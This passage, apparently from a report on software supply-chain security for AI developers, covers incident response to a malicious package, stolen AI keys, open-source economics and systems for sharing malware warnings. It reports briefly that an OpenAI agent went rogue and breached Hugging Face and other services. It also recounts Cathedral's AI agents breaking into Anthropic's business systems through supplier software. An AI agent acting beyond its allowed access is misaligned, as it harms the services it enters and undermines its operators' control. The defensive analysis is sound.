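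1. Tell all staff not to cancel tokens, stop programs or open affected projects until someone has checked their machines.
2. Find every machine that installed the version, without starting Python.
3. Isolate those machines.
4. Copy their disks and save the logs.
5. Replace every credential they could reach, working from a clean machine.
6. Cut off any identity tokens that the malware may have obtained.
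7. Rebuild the machines from a clean base.
8. Check whether anyone has republished the team's own packages or models.

If two people are available, one should start step 8 immediately. It needs only a clean computer, and every hour of delay puts the team's users at risk.

#### Finding the machines

The bill of materials doesn't cover developers' laptops, and using pip to list the packages on one would restart any malware in a Python startup file. The developer can instead use the laptop's ordinary file search to look for a folder called `httplark-0.9.4.dist-info`, which the installer creates beside the package. Installation logs can help identify machines where someone has already removed the package.

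In May 2026 the software company Infinum used its device management system to search every staff computer for traces of the TanStack malware. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* explains that asking engineers to check their own machines would have been slower and less complete, and might have led someone to set off the malware by accident. Infinum found no infected machines, so it did not need the later steps it had prepared.

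Investigators can also infect their own machines. The SANS Internet Storm Center warns that malware hidden in a project's editor or assistant settings can run as soon as someone opens the folder, including a security engineer or an AI agent inspecting it.

#### Isolating before replacing

An attacker who still has access to a machine can also steal any new password that reaches it. This may have happened to Trivy, the scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM. Its maintainers replaced their credentials after an earlier theft in March, but the attacker may have had access to the new ones too, according to iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*.

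Another reason to isolate first is that some malware destroys files when its victim reacts. The malware that Infinum searched for left a program running that, for 24 hours, checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If someone cancelled the token, the program deleted everything in the user's home folder. The Tensorlake malware could do the same under certain conditions.

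Disconnecting the machine usually deals with this. However, Datadog Security Labs describes a 2025 version of Shai-Hulud that tried to delete the home folder if it could neither spread nor send out data, so cutting the connection at the wrong moment might have triggered the deletion. For a laptop with unsaved work, it is probably safer to switch it off completely and copy the disk without starting its operating system. This loses whatever was in memory, which investigators sometimes need. A virtual machine can be paused instead, which preserves both the disk and the memory.

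The risk of deletion shouldn't delay the rest of the response. A temporary build machine has no files worth saving, so the team can cancel its tokens at once. In the known cases the deletion was triggered through a GitHub token, so a team that can't isolate a laptop quickly could start by replacing its other credentials, as long as it keeps the new ones off that laptop. If a stolen GitHub token can publish software to thousands of users, cancelling it immediately may be worth losing one home folder.

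Disk copies show which credentials were on each machine and may show what the malware did with them. If the team rebuilds the machines before copying the disks, it loses that evidence and has to guess.

#### Replacing credentials and cutting off tokens

OX Security advised victims of the agent-framework attack to treat every secret the machine could reach as compromised. That covers more than the keys the application uses. Unit 42 reports that one recent worm collected, among other things, login files for coding assistants, descriptions of a company's servers, and command histories, which may contain passwords typed months ago.

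The furniture assistant's developer could work through its credentials in this order, starting with those that let a thief reach other people or create more credentials:

| Credential | What a thief could do | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing rights | Infect the team's users | Releases that nobody on the team made |
| Source code and cloud accounts | Create new users and keys | Unknown accounts, keys and permissions |
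| Refund server and order database | Take money and customer data | Unusual refunds and large exports |
| Hosted model key | Run up charges | Usage by hour, new keys and changed limits |
| Model hub and coding assistant logins | Read private models and projects | Unknown changes and tool servers |

Replacing a credential means creating a new one, switching the systems over and cancelling the old one. The last step is easy to forget, and the October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that the team had listed for cancellation but never cancelled.

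Identity tokens, which the agent-framework malware also tried to obtain, need separate treatment. StepSecurity warned that replacing stored passwords doesn't cancel tokens that a service has already issued. Eric Paulsen of Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request such tokens "is itself a credential". The developer should therefore review what each build identity may do and which outside systems the cloud account trusts. If a provider can't cancel an individual token, removing the identity's permissions usually makes the token useless until it expires. This also stops legitimate builds, so the developer needs a new identity ready.

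#### Rebuilding, and checking what users received

Deleting the malicious files is quicker than rebuilding a machine, but it removes only what researchers have already found. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* describes how the March malware left behind a program that checked the attackers' server for new code every 50 minutes. When Sonatype contacted the server, it returned a link to a music video, a trick to mislead researchers. Other machines could have received something different, so no published list of malicious files can be relied on to cover everything on them.

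A clean base is a fresh installation or a backup from before the malicious package arrived. The developer also has to delete the package from internal mirrors and caches, as NHI Management Group's *What should teams do in the first 24 to 72 hours* points out, or the rebuilt machine may install it again.

Finally, the team compares every recent release under its name with its own records. The first Shai-Hulud worm infected the 20 most popular packages that a stolen npm token could publish, and the later version that Datadog studied infected up to 100. If the team finds a release it didn't make, it has to warn its users.

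A model hub has to check everything it hosts. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, confirmed that the company's published packages were clean, and advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* that OpenAI later identified the intruder as one of its own agents.

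### 39 minutes and 14 days

News reports usually give the time a malicious package was available, which was 39 minutes in total for agent-framework. For an organisation that installed one, the time until it replaces its credentials matters much more. Suppose httplark 0.9.4 was available for 39 minutes too:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 0, 09:00 | The attacker publishes the malicious version |
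| Day 0, 09:20 | The developer's pipeline installs it, and the malware copies the keys |
| Day 0, 09:39 | The registry removes the package |
| Day 0, 13:50 | The thief starts using the keys |
| Day 14, 09:20 | The developer replaces the keys |

The four-and-a-half-hour delay before the attacker starts using stolen keys comes from the October attack on LiteLLM. After that delay, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to find out which AI models the keys gave access to.

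The stolen keys work for 14 days, or 20,160 minutes, which is more than 500 times as long as the package was available. If the registry had removed the package at 09:25, fewer other companies would have installed it, but this developer's loss would be the same. A simple estimate of that loss is

loss = r × (D − d)

where r is the cost per day of misuse, D is the time from theft to replacement and d is the time before the thief starts. If the thief uses a hosted model key at a cost of $500 a day, the losses are:

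| Keys replaced after | Time in use by the thief | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | None | $0 |
| 1 day | 19.5 hours | About $410 |
| 3 days | 2.8 days | About $1,400 |
| 14 days | 13.8 days | About $6,900 |

Real losses are spread less evenly over time. A thief who copies the order database on the first afternoon has done most of the harm by evening, and replacing the password later doesn't bring the data back. Other thieves wait, as happened when the security company Permiso deliberately leaked a cloud key on GitHub in 2024. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes but began using it heavily only about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Replacing the key even after 14 days would have prevented nearly all of this use, so a late replacement is still worth making.

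Fourteen days is not an extreme assumption. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the keys stolen in the March attack on LiteLLM still worked almost five months later, according to 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць*. Affected organisations had said publicly that they had replaced all the stolen keys.

### Stolen AI keys and token jacking

Companies that use hosted models face a further loss, because stolen keys to commercial models are easy to sell. Unit 42 calls this theft token jacking. The buyers are often resellers known as transfer stations, which offer access to well-known models at a fraction of the official price. Their software sends each customer's request to the real provider using one of many stolen keys, and the provider bills the key's owner.

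Victims can take a long time to notice, because many providers set no limit on use by default and bill at the end of a cycle. In cases Unit 42 has handled, resellers used exposed keys within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. Unit 42 says victims have little chance of getting the money back. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* also describes sellers who get cheap access by exploiting cloud providers' free credits and startup discounts rather than by stealing it.

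Cancelling the stolen key may not end the loss, because a thief with a developer's account can create more keys, raise the spending limit and switch off the alerts. Raj Shastrakar of Unit 42 told Business Standard that companies often give developer accounts high limits and broad permissions to encourage experiments, which makes these accounts especially valuable to thieves.

Unit 42 recommends short-lived keys, spending limits, and keys that work only from the company's own network, which would be useless to someone reselling stolen keys. It also recommends sending all requests through an AI gateway, a central service that holds the keys and monitors their use. Unit 42's parent company sells such a gateway. A gateway makes keys easier to monitor and replace, but it also puts them all in one place, which made the LiteLLM gateway a valuable target.

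For a small company, a spending limit is probably the best place to start. If the furniture assistant normally spends $40 a day and its limit is $100, a thief can add at most $60 a day. Over the 13.8 days in the example, the theft would cost about $830 instead of $6,900. The assistant would also stop answering in the affected languages whenever the thief used up the day's limit. This would annoy customers, but the developer would probably discover the theft on the first day.

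## Why one organisation cannot secure its supply chain alone

A developer can follow all the advice so far and still install a malicious release, because the security of most dependencies is up to people who work elsewhere. Suppose a project has 500 dependencies. Its team chose 20 of them, and those brought in the rest. Suppose also that attackers have a 0.05% chance of compromising any one of them in a given year. The chance that they compromise at least one is

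1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 22%

The team can look closely at its 20, pick projects with good habits and perhaps pay for a security review. That makes very little difference to the total:

| Change | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1% |
| Halve the risk of the chosen 20 | 21.7% |
| Remove the risk of the chosen 20 completely | 21.3% |
| Halve the risk of all 500 | 11.8% |

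These figures are illustrative, and the 0.05% is invented. At 0.1%, the starting chance would be 39%, but halving the risk of the chosen 20 would still lower it by less than one percentage point.

The formula also assumes that dependencies are compromised independently, but one stolen credential can open many packages. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a study of tool servers, cites earlier research showing that a small set of maintainers accounts for much of the risk in npm. Suppose ten people controlled 50 packages each, and a thief who got into one account always infected all 50. The yearly chance of an attack would fall to about 0.5%, but each attack would infect 50 packages at once, so the average number infected per year would stay the same.

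### Who pays for an attack

The people who could prevent an attack often don't suffer its consequences. The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy and harmed organisations further down the supply chain. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that attackers used LiteLLM to get into Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models. Mercor now faces several class action lawsuits over leaked personal information, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company. The breach also revealed how Anthropic names its models, which helped outsiders guess the online location of Claude Mythos, a model with restricted access.

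Better protection of Trivy's release process might have prevented all of this, but Trivy's maintainers don't pay Mercor's legal costs. Economists call such a cost an externality. Even conscientious people tend to spend too little on preventing harm that falls mostly on others.

Users who could pay for prevention have a similar problem. Suppose 1,000 companies use a small library, and each loses an average of $500 a year to attacks on it. A $50,000 security review that halved this risk would save them $250,000 a year in total, but only $250 each. No company would gain by paying for the review on its own, and each would prefer that another paid.

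*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding and fixing software flaws, notes that many companies depend critically on open-source software but contribute unevenly to its upkeep. It proposes that they use AI to review the components they rely on and send the maintainers tested fixes. This is more realistic than it used to be because AI makes such reviews cheaper. If a review cost $200 instead of $50,000, each company in the example would have a reason to do one, but the maintainer might then receive 1,000 reports about the same library.

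### Few maintainers, with little time

Over 96% of codebases contain open-source software, according to *Building a Method* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate public funding for such software. Small groups, and sometimes individuals, maintain many of the projects. The paper describes maintainers' growing concern about businesses that profit from volunteers' work without contributing, and about burnout, which AI-generated reports are making worse.

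*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* explains why more vulnerability reports don't necessarily make software safer. Someone has to check each report, decide how urgent it is, and write and release a fix. A company's security team can budget time for this, but many open-source maintainers do it on nights and weekends. A maintainer who has five free hours a week and needs two hours to check each report can't finish checking three in a week, even without writing any fixes. Attackers can use the same AI tools as defenders to find flaws, and they don't have to fix them.

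Volunteers who are behind on bug reports are unlikely to rebuild their release process, and a sole maintainer has nobody else to approve a release.

Unpaid work is only part of the problem, though. Trivy, LiteLLM and agent-framework all belong to companies with paid staff. LiteLLM's team forgot to cancel the key behind the October attack, a mistake that can happen at any level of funding. Paying maintainers would probably help most with the small indirect dependencies that few people think about.

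### What a single user can see

In December 2024, attackers published malicious versions of a popular Python package from Ultralytics, a company that makes image-recognition models. These versions secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how users worked out what had happened. Some reported a discrepancy in the release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Developers of ComfyUI and comic-translate, two programs that used the package, separately warned others after detecting the mining. People shared their findings on GitHub, where the main thread drew more than 150 interactions.

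Cryptocurrency mining is relatively easy to notice because it keeps the processor busy, but a credential stealer may make only one short connection. Suppose 1,000 companies install a credential stealer on the same morning, and each also sees 20 harmless connections that are unfamiliar. The malicious connection doesn't stand out to any one company because it is one of 21 unfamiliar connections. Someone who could see all the companies' logs would find that 1,000 of them had contacted the same new address.

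Official lists of flaws are a poor substitute for such comparisons. Nguyen, Le and Babar trained a classifier to find security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, and used it to help collect 312,868 discussions from more than 4,600 AI projects. Only 320 of these were linked to a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a known flaw. Earlier research they cite found that flaws could take up to 392 days to appear in a public database.

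The gap between 320 and 312,868 overstates how much the official lists miss. The study counts accidental problems as security issues, and the most common kind was incompatible software that crashed or became unstable. Most of those cases would not qualify for a CVE number. The researchers also checked a sample of the posts by hand and found that 13.3% were not about security.

They then analysed 753 discussions in detail and counted the problems and solutions in them:

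| Area | Problems | Solutions | Solutions per 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and the systems it runs on | 945 | 369 | 39 |
| Dependencies and outside services | 339 | 289 | 85 |
| Models | 164 | 33 | 20 |
| Data | 77 | 6 | 8 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because one solution can address several problems. Still, a team with a vulnerable package can often copy another team's fix, such as upgrading or replacing the package, while teams have far fewer fixes to copy for models and data. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers mostly worked around a model's flaws by changing prompts or inputs. Researchers have proposed more direct defences, but few have become tools that an ordinary team can use. Each team is therefore likely to repeat work that others have done.

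### Why buyers can't compare security

A developer choosing between two packages can compare their features and documentation, but will find it much harder to learn whether the maintainers keep a publishing token on an old laptop, or how quickly they would notice a stolen account. Popularity doesn't reveal these things either, and attackers can fake it, as the 244,000 downloads of the false privacy filter showed.

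In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the quality of the cars for sale falls. A software supplier that spends more on security has trouble charging more for it, because customers can't see the added security. Maintainers of free packages can't charge more at all, so they get even less in return for a careful release process.

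Publishing more information helps only if users can interpret it. *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2026), a workshop report, distinguishes transparency from visibility. A supply chain is transparent if people can easily retrieve information about each part of it, and visible if they can identify the measures that matter to them. A public repository with ten years of code changes is very transparent, but a buyer with only an afternoon to review it may learn little about the risk of a hijacked release. The report also warns that attackers can use the same information to disrupt a supply chain.

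Tool servers are even harder to judge. According to *Same Name, Different Server*, the MCP registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, so a buyer who reviewed a server in March can't use the registry to check whether its tools have changed by June.

### Anthropic, October 2026

Large companies can afford security teams and ask their suppliers detailed questions, but they are still exposed. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems. Abdullahi reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) that Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. The flaws were in commercial programs that Anthropic and other companies use for sales and administration, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

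The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports Cathedral's claim that its agents found ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Cathedral called the weakness of ordinary business software a "wake-up call for every company in America". It also says it kept its data access to a minimum.

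Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It says they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, and that they had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes a statement in which Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's reward programme for security researchers by not disclosing everything it did.

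Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that both sides have an interest in their own version. Cathedral sells AI security to the US government and to companies, so an alarming report is good advertising. Anthropic was preparing to go public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Washington Post and considered them significant. He called connections to outside software a problem for every company, but he also thought Anthropic could have done much better.

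Neither company disputes that the researchers got in through products from Anthropic's suppliers. If Anthropic is right about the days of failed attempts, its own software withstood the same researchers. Infobae suggests an economic reason, which is that protecting the sales software takes engineering time away from the next model.

Anthropic also depended on its suppliers for the repair. It switched off the affected programs and turned them back on once the vendors had confirmed fixes, according to 凤凰网. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security told TechRadar that someone independent should verify that the way in is closed. Few customers can do that for a commercial program whose code they can't read.

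### What one organisation can still do

A company's own engineers still affect how secure it is. On Anthropic's account, the researchers never reached the model weights, and the company's own monitoring helped it to shut them out. Stamos's criticism also makes sense only if Anthropic could have done more by itself. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs therefore went too far when he concluded from the case that a company is only as secure as its weakest supplier, whatever its own engineers do.

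The calculation at the start of this section is similarly limited, because it gives the chance that attackers compromise a dependency, not the chance that a particular developer installs the bad version. In the earlier sample of ten attacks, a seven-day waiting period would have avoided eight. If that rate held in general, the chance that a malicious release reaches the developer would fall from 22% to about 4.9%. That is a bigger improvement than halving the risk of all 500 dependencies, and one person can make the change in a few minutes. Doing both would reduce the chance to about 2.5%. The benefit of waiting would still be large if it avoided only half of such attacks.

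Many of the problems that developers report are also within their control. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample, the most frequent complaint about dependencies was outdated packages with known flaws, for which a newer version often exists. One discussion described how ComfyUI users had copied a command without understanding it and exposed more than 1,000 installations to the internet. The same researchers studied flagged models still in use and found that hardly any of the code that loaded them had safeguards. Companies can fix these mistakes, and adopt lock files, without an industry-wide solution.

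But the waiting period works only because security companies and registries examine new releases in the meantime. The remaining 4.9% are attacks that nobody stops within a week. A single developer can limit what those attacks reach, but finding them sooner and making them rarer both depend on other people. Shared warnings and common standards are meant to help with both.

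## Sharing warnings about malicious packages and models

When someone discovers a malicious package, a warning has to reach both the registry, so that nobody else installs the package, and everyone who already has. Warnings about packages now follow a well-organised and partly automatic process, but warnings about models and agent skills mostly spread through blog posts and news reports.

### From the finder to a blocked installation

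Suppose a security company notices that version 0.9.4 of a Python package called httplark steals credentials. The company reports the package to PyPI, whose administrators check the report and quarantine the release. Someone then adds a record of the malicious release to a public database. Scanners at other organisations read the record and search their own projects for httplark.

In the March attack on LiteLLM, PyPI (2026) received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and needed another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine the package. If the download rate was steady, about 56,000 of the 119,000 downloads came after that report.

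PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. A few volunteers and outside reporters help him. In 2025 PyPI dealt with 66% of more than 2,000 malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24 hours. Any malicious packages in the remaining 8%, which is at least 160 reports, stayed up for longer than a one-day waiting period.

Quarantining one malicious release may not be enough, because attackers can publish another, as they did with agent-framework. A registry should probably block all new releases of a hijacked package until its owners have secured their account.

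#### The public database

The Open Source Security Foundation launched a public collection of malicious-package reports in 2023. OpenSSF started with more than 15,000 reports, which came from its own analysis project, GitHub and the security company Checkmarx. The records use the OSV format, which developers originally created for accidental flaws, so tools that read flaw warnings can read these too. Douglas (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, explains that the identifiers of malicious packages begin with MAL-, while those of ordinary flaws typically begin with CVE-. A shortened record for the invented httplark would look like this:

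```
{ "id": "MAL-2026-…",
  "summary": "Malicious code in httplark (PyPI)",
  "affected": [{
    "package": { "ecosystem": "PyPI", "name": "httplark" },
    "versions": ["0.9.4"] }] }
```

The OSV record *Malicious code in openai-agents-helpers (npm)* describes a package whose name suggests an add-on for OpenAI's agent software. Amazon's security scanner, Inspector, found that the package's install script collected the user's GitHub login, email addresses and cloud account names.

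GitHub copies OpenSSF's records into its own database and can alert any project that uses a listed package. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that using these records extended malware alerts from npm to eight package ecosystems, including PyPI. Building detection for all eight would have taken GitHub years. Project owners have to turn on the alerts themselves.

Developers can also use OSV-Scanner, a free tool that compares a lock file or bill of materials with the database. Douglas recommends running it in the build pipeline, where it can reject a change that adds a malicious package. That check covers only what the change adds, so it misses a package already in use when researchers found the malware. A scheduled scan of the whole project catches such packages, though a nightly scan delays the warning by 12 hours on average. A company with its own package server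 can configure the server to flag any package with a MAL- identifier, as Cloudsmith explains for its own product.

| Step | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| First report to quarantine | LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| Upload to quarantine | agent-framework, first malicious release | 31 minutes |
| Report to PyPI's response | All malware reports in 2025 | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours |
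| Upload to a database record | Most malicious packages | Within 3 days |

The three-day figure is an estimate from Douglas, who works for Cloudsmith. When a popular package is hijacked, the registry has usually removed the malicious release by then. The record is still useful for finding machines that installed the release earlier and copies that remain on internal mirrors.

None of GitHub's eight ecosystems is a model hub, so the furniture assistant's developer would get no such alert about a backdoor in Larch.

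### When a warning is wrong

GitHub publishes malware warnings without human review, because waiting days for a review would give attackers more time. A false report about a popular package could lead thousands of projects to remove something harmless. An attacker who compromised one of the sources of these reports could cause this deliberately.

GitHub's importer limits how many warnings it can create at once. If a batch exceeds the limit, the importer publishes none of it and alerts staff. Each warning links to the change in OpenSSF's collection that it came from, and staff can withdraw a whole batch in one step.

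The limit could delay an urgent warning if a flood of unrelated malicious packages stops the import. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reports that one account published more than 150,000 malicious packages within days.

OpenSSF moves false reports to a separate folder and marks them as withdrawn. Tools that use the data have to check for withdrawals as well as new reports, or they will keep blocking packages that OpenSSF has cleared.

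Researchers also disagree about what to count. According to SC Media, the security company Sonatype counted more than 454,600 new malicious packages in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that ReversingLabs counted just over 10,000. The difference is too large to come from better detection alone, and floods of near-identical packages may explain much of it. This disagreement makes it hard to estimate how many malicious packages the public database misses.

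### Flaws and signs of attack

Organisations share two kinds of security information, which need almost opposite treatment. A flaw is a mistake that someone has to fix, while a sign of attack, such as the name of a malicious package or the address it contacts, is something organisations should block immediately.

| | Flaw | Sign of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A bug in modelbay that lets outsiders read files | httplark 0.9.4 and the address it contacts |
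| Who knows about it at first | Often only the finder | The attacker |
| When to publish | Usually when a fix is ready | Immediately |
| What users should do | Install the fixed version | Block it and replace stolen credentials |

Some secrecy about software flaws protects users. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the software's maker and the finder to publish at the same time, so that users get clear instructions along with the news. Delaying a warning about a malicious package mostly helps the attacker, who already knows everything in it. Investigators sometimes have a reason to wait, though, such as watching a server that the attacker would abandon if the warning named it.

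CISA's January 2025 guide for the AI industry has one checklist for ongoing attacks and another for new flaws, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the contributors to the guide.

### Why CVE fits malicious code poorly

DevGuard's *OSSF Malicious Packages* distinguishes the intentional attacks in OpenSSF's collection from the unintentional weaknesses in CVE, the catalogue that assigns standard numbers to known flaws.

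A typical CVE entry names a product, the affected versions, a severity score and a version that fixes the problem. A lookalike package has no fixed version because the whole package is malicious, so the only remedy is to delete it. A severity score also adds little, since any program that steals credentials is urgent. CVE works better for hijacked releases of genuine software, which have clean versions. For example, the backdoor that an attacker hid in the compression tool xz in 2024 has the number CVE-2024-3094.

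Malicious model files are harder to describe than malicious packages because many models have no version numbers. A useful warning would give the repository's commit hash and the hash of each malicious file.

Backdoored weights are even harder to describe in a shared warning. Hashes alone would miss fine-tuned versions, so a record would also need to list known models derived from the original. It would also need to state the evidence for a backdoor, because a trigger may be only a fingerprint that the maker added to identify the model. There may also be no fix to list.

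One way to close these gaps is to extend the OSV format and leave CVE for accidental flaws. When OpenSSF introduced its collection, it proposed adding fields for the type of attack and for signs of compromise, such as addresses the malware contacts. Similar fields for model hashes and parent models would deal with much of the problem above. The other option, giving every malicious package a CVE number, would put everything in the catalogue most companies already follow. But by Sonatype's count, it would add hundreds of thousands of entries a year, many for packages that registries soon delete.

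The companies that supply and promote this data also have a commercial interest in it. Checkmarx sells security scanning, and Cloudsmith sells a package server that uses MAL- identifiers. More detailed records make such products more useful, but they also help people who use only the free tools. The commercial interest is a reason to have someone other than the vendors decide what counts as malicious, but not a reason to reject the idea.

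### Gold Eagle

The newest US programme, Gold Eagle, is a clearinghouse that deals mainly with software vulnerabilities. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026, six weeks after President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14409 (White House, 2026). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help prioritise and distribute patches, but doesn't mention malicious packages.

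The Treasury Department hosts Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. In August, CISA released the part that receives vulnerability reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, this part checks reports, removes duplicates, and passes suitable ones to VINCE, the platform CISA already uses to coordinate fixes with software makers.

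Removing duplicate reports could help overloaded open-source maintainers a lot. If many companies used AI and found the same flaw, Gold Eagle would ideally send the maintainer a single report.

Gold Eagle would do much less about httplark, because there is no mistake to patch. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, organisations should keep reporting active incidents through the existing channels. The White House promises to distribute "threat and remediation information", so Gold Eagle may also share some signs of attack, but the work the White House describes is mostly about vulnerabilities.

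Keeping information secret is also a bigger problem for Gold Eagle than for a database of malicious packages, because a list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers. At launch, officials told The Record that they were still working out how to distribute the information without leaks. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the government had not specified how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run daily operations.

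Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the programme mainly coordinates fixes rather than ordering companies to make them. Shane Barney, a former government security chief now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*) that companies have little detail about how the law would protect them if they reported a flaw. He expects them to be particularly reluctant to report flaws that have no fix. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

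### The AI sharing centre and the October task force

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is an organisation through which companies exchange warnings. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed one for AI, called the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. It would probably cover flaws in models as well as attacks such as autonomous malware, so it would suit a warning about a backdoored model better than Gold Eagle would. In early 2026, only a draft memo existed, and Nick Andersen of CISA said there was no timeline.

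On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report to the president. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that the task force does not include CISA, the agency with the most experience of sharing warnings with companies. Under its charter, the task force will consider whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

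At a meeting on 12 November, members of the AI task force that advises the president discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that the discussion produced no rule or new legal protection. Nothing the task force has announced so far would get a warning about a malicious package to the people who use it.

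### The 2015 Act

US companies that share security information rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also called CISA, like the agency. Congress had not renewed the act by 5 December 2026, six days before it was due to lapse.

Suppose the furniture assistant's developer sends other companies and the government the address that httplark contacted, along with a description of how the malware works. The Act protects the developer from lawsuits over sharing this information and over monitoring its own systems to obtain it. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists further protections. Sharing the information with competitors doesn't break competition law, nobody can obtain it through a public records request, and the developer keeps its rights to trade secrets and legal confidentiality. The Act also limits what federal agencies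 may do with the information. The Act doesn't protect the developer from lawsuits by customers over the breach itself.

The Act has lapsed twice. It expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored it on 12 November. It lapsed again for a few days at the end of January 2026, until a law of 3 February extended it to 30 September and retroactively covered the gaps, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A later law moved the expiry date to 11 December.

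A longer renewal has wide support. Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep it. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the main obstacle to a separate renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to address free-speech concerns.

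On 3 December the Senate majority leader began the procedure for a large bill that could include both government funding and the defence bill. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that negotiators had not finished the text. Two days later, Representative Joe Courtney predicted that Congress would extend temporary funding into March, Defense Daily reported in *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*. Another short extension of the Act seems likely because earlier funding bills included extensions, but neither lawmaker mentioned one.

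Government officials say that Gold Eagle depends on the Act. A lapse would probably have less effect on warnings about malicious packages, because reports to PyPI and records in OpenSSF's collection seldom contain a company's confidential information, and many reporters live outside the United States. According to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, the 2025 lapse also seems to have had only a limited effect on sharing.

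The Act matters more when companies compare private logs, as the 1,000 companies in the earlier example would have to do, because their lawyers might not allow it without legal protection. The law firm Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telecommunications companies. But the firm advises companies that benefit from the Act, and it doesn't estimate how the response would have gone without it.

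### European and industry channels

Europe also has separate channels for sharing information about flaws and signs of attack. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, opened a public vulnerability database in 2025. National response teams use an EU network to exchange warnings about attacks. Many organisations also use MISP, a free platform that sends hashes and malicious addresses directly from one organisation's systems to another's. Luxembourg's response centre, CIRCL, leads its development. EU law makes some reporting mandatory.

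Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and flaws with each other. The furniture assistant's developer is too small to join such a group. Industry centres can help by passing information on to their members. For example, WaterISAC, the US water industry's centre, takes part in Gold Eagle and plans to send its members relevant information, according to its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. No such centre serves small software companies in general, so they depend mostly on public databases.

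### How much sharing helps

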